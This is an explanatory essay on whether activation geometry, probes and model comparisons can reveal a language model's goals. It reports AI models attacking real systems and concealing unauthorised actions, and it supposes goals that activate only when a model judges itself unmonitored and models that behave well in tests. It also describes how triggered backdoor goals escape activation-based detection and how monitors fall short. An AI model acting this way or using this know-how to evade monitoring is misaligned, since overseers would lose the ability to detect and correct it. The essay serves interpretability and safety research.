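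The researchers then computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network had already detected the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Steering dimensionality requires a vector to both induce and suppress a behaviour, and neither of these vectors did both.

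Mini and colleagues add that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. The vector may therefore be part of how the network represents the maze, rather than what makes it seek cheese, in which case subtracting it would hide the cheese without removing the goal.

This is still the clearest case of intervening on something a network pursues, and it depended on observing thousands of the network's choices. Without those observations, the researchers would have had eleven grids that tracked a yellow object, but they could not have known that the network sometimes went to a corner instead.

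### Monitors in use

The laboratories have moved towards uses of interpretability that don't require a complete account of a model's goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described giving up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks in favour of problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

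Some of that work is investigating incidents. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the interpretability team helps work out what a model was responding to when it acted. Other work concerns monitoring. Written reasoning reveals less than it used to in Anthropic's models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

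Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

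## What can the geometry not show about a goal?

A dimension count or a principal component describes how activations vary across a set of texts. A model can have a goal that doesn't vary across those texts, or that none of them activates, so even a perfect measurement of the activations' geometry could miss it.

### Goals that are always active

Suppose a shopping assistant tries to sell its owner's brand in every conversation, and this goal adds the same vector g to every activation. Centring removes g, along with anything else that is the same for every text.

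Other methods also fail to detect a goal that adds the same vector g to every activation. Adding g changes neither the distances between activations, which TwoNN uses, nor the difference between the mean activations of two groups of texts. Without centring, g remains in the data, but it is mixed with everything else the texts have in common.

Real goals may not be this uniform. An assistant that pursues sales would probably track whether the user is about to buy, which varies between conversations. PCA could pick up that variation, but an assistant that only predicts what users will do might track the same thing.

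A better solution is to compare the model with a version that lacks the goal. If both versions process the same texts and differ in nothing else, the difference between their average activations is g. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text much like its fine-tuning data.

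When GPT-5 was given these activation results, it identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after sending them up to five prompts. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers suspect that the models overfit. All the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so a constant push towards that subject helps the models predict them. When the researchers restored the original model's value along the direction of this push, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

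The trace depends on how narrow the training is. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing in one unrelated text for every fine-tuning text kept GPT-5 from reliably identifying the subject. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, so the experiment mostly recovered the subject of the training rather than a goal. A goal that formed gradually during long and varied training would be harder to isolate, because earlier versions of the model would differ from the final one in many other ways.

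### Goals that wait for a trigger

Comparing models doesn't help if the goal affects activations only under a trigger that is missing from the stimulus set. Suppose an assistant promotes its owner's brand only when the user mentions a wedding. Its activation is x + t·g, where x is the activation without the goal, g is the change the goal adds, and t is 1 for texts that mention a wedding and 0 for the rest. If no text in the stimulus set mentions a wedding, the activations are the same as those of a model without the goal.

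Activations from only a few triggered texts may not reveal the goal. Suppose the goal adds a vector g to the activations when the trigger is present. If a share p of the texts contain the trigger, independently of everything else, the goal adds a variance of p(1 − p) times the squared length of g. If g has a length of 10 and one text in a thousand contains the trigger, the added variance is about 0.1, which is easy to overlook among thousands of axes with a variance of 1.

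Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes people's active beliefs and desires from inactive ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the inactive ones in the weights.

The argument holds only if the goal has no effect without its trigger. Training a model to respond to a trigger might also change its activations on texts that don't contain it, and only experiments can show whether it does. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe doesn't settle this, because the prompts it flagged contained the trigger, even though the two short texts used to build it did not. Such a probe can detect when a model is about to misbehave, but it can't reveal a hidden goal before the trigger appears.

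The probe may also work less well on other planted behaviours. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several triggered behaviours in six open models and tried to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Their version of Anthropic's probe had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.74, depending on the model, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder. But some of the behaviours, such as mislabelling the sentiment of film reviews, aren't obviously misconduct, so a probe for misconduct might miss them.

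Researchers can also search for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract the training examples that planted the trigger, since models may memorise them. Without being given the triggers, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned a fixed response to a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. A goal that arose in ordinary training might have no trigger phrase to find, for instance if it became active whenever the model classified the situation as unmonitored.

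### The same representation with opposite uses

Suppose two models estimate how much each possible reply would benefit the user, and both store the estimate along the same line in the activations of one layer. One model chooses the reply with the highest estimate, and the other chooses the lowest. On the same texts, their activations at that layer are identical, so their principal components, participation ratios and probe results are too.

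Dimension counts may not separate the models at later layers either. Suppose the helpful and harmful models both estimate the helpfulness of three replies as −2, 0 and 3. A later layer turns these estimates into scores. The helpful model keeps the values, while the harmful model flips their signs to get 2, 0 and −3. Flipping the signs leaves every variance and distance unchanged, so the dimension counts still match, even though the helpful model chooses the most helpful reply and the harmful model chooses the least helpful one.

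Chalmers makes the related point that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the full proposition isn't enough to identify a goal, because believing that a war has begun is different from wanting one.

We can tell the two models apart by changing the estimate. If we raise it for a mediocre reply, the helpful model becomes more likely to give that reply and the harmful model less likely. But we first have to find the line, and methods that rank directions by variance may miss it. *Representation biases* describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, one easy and one hard. It answered both correctly on new inputs, but the easy answer accounted for more than half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard answer for about 5%.

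The paper warns that causal tests don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based methods. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other causes that normally matter, making one mechanism look like the only one. In principle, a system could use information that is almost impossible to find. For example, *homomorphic encryption* lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so no simple probe could read those numbers. It is too slow for many practical purposes, though, and there is no evidence that language models do anything like it.

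### Different goals with the same steps

Many goals share intermediate steps. An agent whose goal is to get through a locked door and one whose goal is to collect keys will both walk to the key. If researchers record the agents only on the way there, they will see the same moves, and may also see the same activations if the activations represent only the next step.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the target square. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The runs with the door could not have revealed this attraction,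 because the model needed the key to reach the target. Without the door, the model reached the target in 98.9% of runs, so the key was probably more of a distraction than a rival goal.

More data from the same situations may not settle which goal an agent has. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions, which assign a value to each outcome, can fit even unlimited data equally well. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best.

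*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that we often don't need to know the exact reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. This holds when one reward function is double another, but not when an assistant might be trying either to solve users' problems or to win their approval. Those two goals produce the same answers while users can recognise a good solution, but different answers when a bad solution looks convincing.

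Testing the model in new situations can distinguish such goals. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenters design the environments and the agent observes everything, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. A model with a harmful goal might also behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

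### Few dimensions, many goals

A small number of dimensions doesn't imply a small number of goals, because nearly perpendicular directions can greatly outnumber dimensions. Even a plane can represent many goals if only one is active at a time. Suppose 100 goals are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 3.6° apart, and each is active equally often. If there is little noise, the angle identifies the active goal. But the participation ratio is 2, the same as for four arrows at right angles.

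Low dimension limits how goals can combine. If later layers receive only two numbers, they can't recover the separate strengths of 100 goals that vary independently, at least with a linear readout. But low dimension doesn't limit how many goals the model can switch between or how complicated each one is.

A low-dimensional goal can still be harmful. A single direction may only switch on a behaviour whose details are in the weights. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' models, strengthening a single feature produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

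### What does it mean for a model to have a goal?

Philosophers disagree about when a system has a goal. Behavioural accounts attribute a goal if doing so helps to predict what the system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it optimises some measure of success. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses a similar view, called *interpretationism*, and stresses that it can apply to very simple creatures without assuming they are conscious or intelligent.

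Mechanistic accounts look for internal states that cause a model's behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

Failure is hard to interpret from behaviour alone, because a mouse that never reaches the cheese may not want it or may be unable to find it. Internal evidence can help distinguish these cases. Arghal and colleagues used nonlinear probes to decode a rough map of where GPT-OSS-20B placed itself and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A step away from the real target may therefore come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal.

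Behaviour can also leave the content of a goal unclear. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry.

Mechanistic accounts of goals also face problems. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a system may not represent its goal at all. For example, a mouse could find cheese by looking for something yellow. In research on real mice, brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly.

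Their own experiment is less convincing, because it only shows that the task a network has learned can be hard to read from its raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But the weights determine what each network does, so they must contain that information, and running a network on a few inputs should reveal its task.

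*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers have to observe behaviour in many contexts before they can interpret internal states. To tell whether people believe a claim or only accept it for practical purposes, we can change the stakes and see whether they still rely on it. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to make this distinction. They suggest varying a model's prompts, tools and conversation history, and using the resulting behaviour to guide work on its internals.

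Goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. Smith and colleagues point out that we can be fairly sure animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, but researchers disagree about which drives, if any, a language model has. In an ordinary conversation, a model also does little besides talk, so if it contradicts itself, we have no separate actions to show which statement it believes. Experiments in which models act in an environment avoid some of this ambiguity.

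Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, which goes further than their examples require. We can find out whether the mouse will go to the cheese in a new maze even if we never find a unique description of what it wants. If a goal is an outcome that a model's choices would promote across varied situations, we want to predict how the model will behave in those situations. Activations matter because they may provide evidence about its behaviour in situations we can't test.

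### What low-dimensional structure is good for

If researchers know which state to look for and have labelled examples of it, they can monitor for it using a single direction, which takes little compute. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-entry activations, scoring a token takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion to process the token. The main probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) scores an AI agent at the last token of its input, before it has written anything. The researchers also trained a classifier on the words in the same transcripts, to check how much the probe gains from activations and how much from training on labelled examples.

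A monitor can be useful without explaining how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the main job of a safety filter is to flag danger. Even a direction that the model doesn't use, like coordinate B in the three-coordinate example, can do this as long as it stays correlated with the danger, so researchers need to keep checking that correlation.

Low-dimensional structure can also help compare models. If two versions of a model process the same texts, researchers can use a shift in the average activation or a new axis of variation to decide where to look for a change. Comparing directions works only for related models, but researchers can compare dimension counts for unrelated ones too.

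Such comparisons can suggest hypotheses for causal tests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared copies of Qwen3-8B with and without a planted behaviour on the same triggered prompts, and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that changed most. They did this for three behaviours, and five features appeared in at least two of the lists. They suppressed and strengthened each of these five in models with four other planted behaviours. Suppressing one feature eliminated triggered refusals and reduced triggered unsafe advice by 81%. But intervening on any of the five features reduced sentiment errors by at most 42% when the researchers had planted the errors by editing the model's weights directly. The comparison narrowed about 65,000 features to five candidates, but the researchers needed interventions to find out which behaviours each one controlled.
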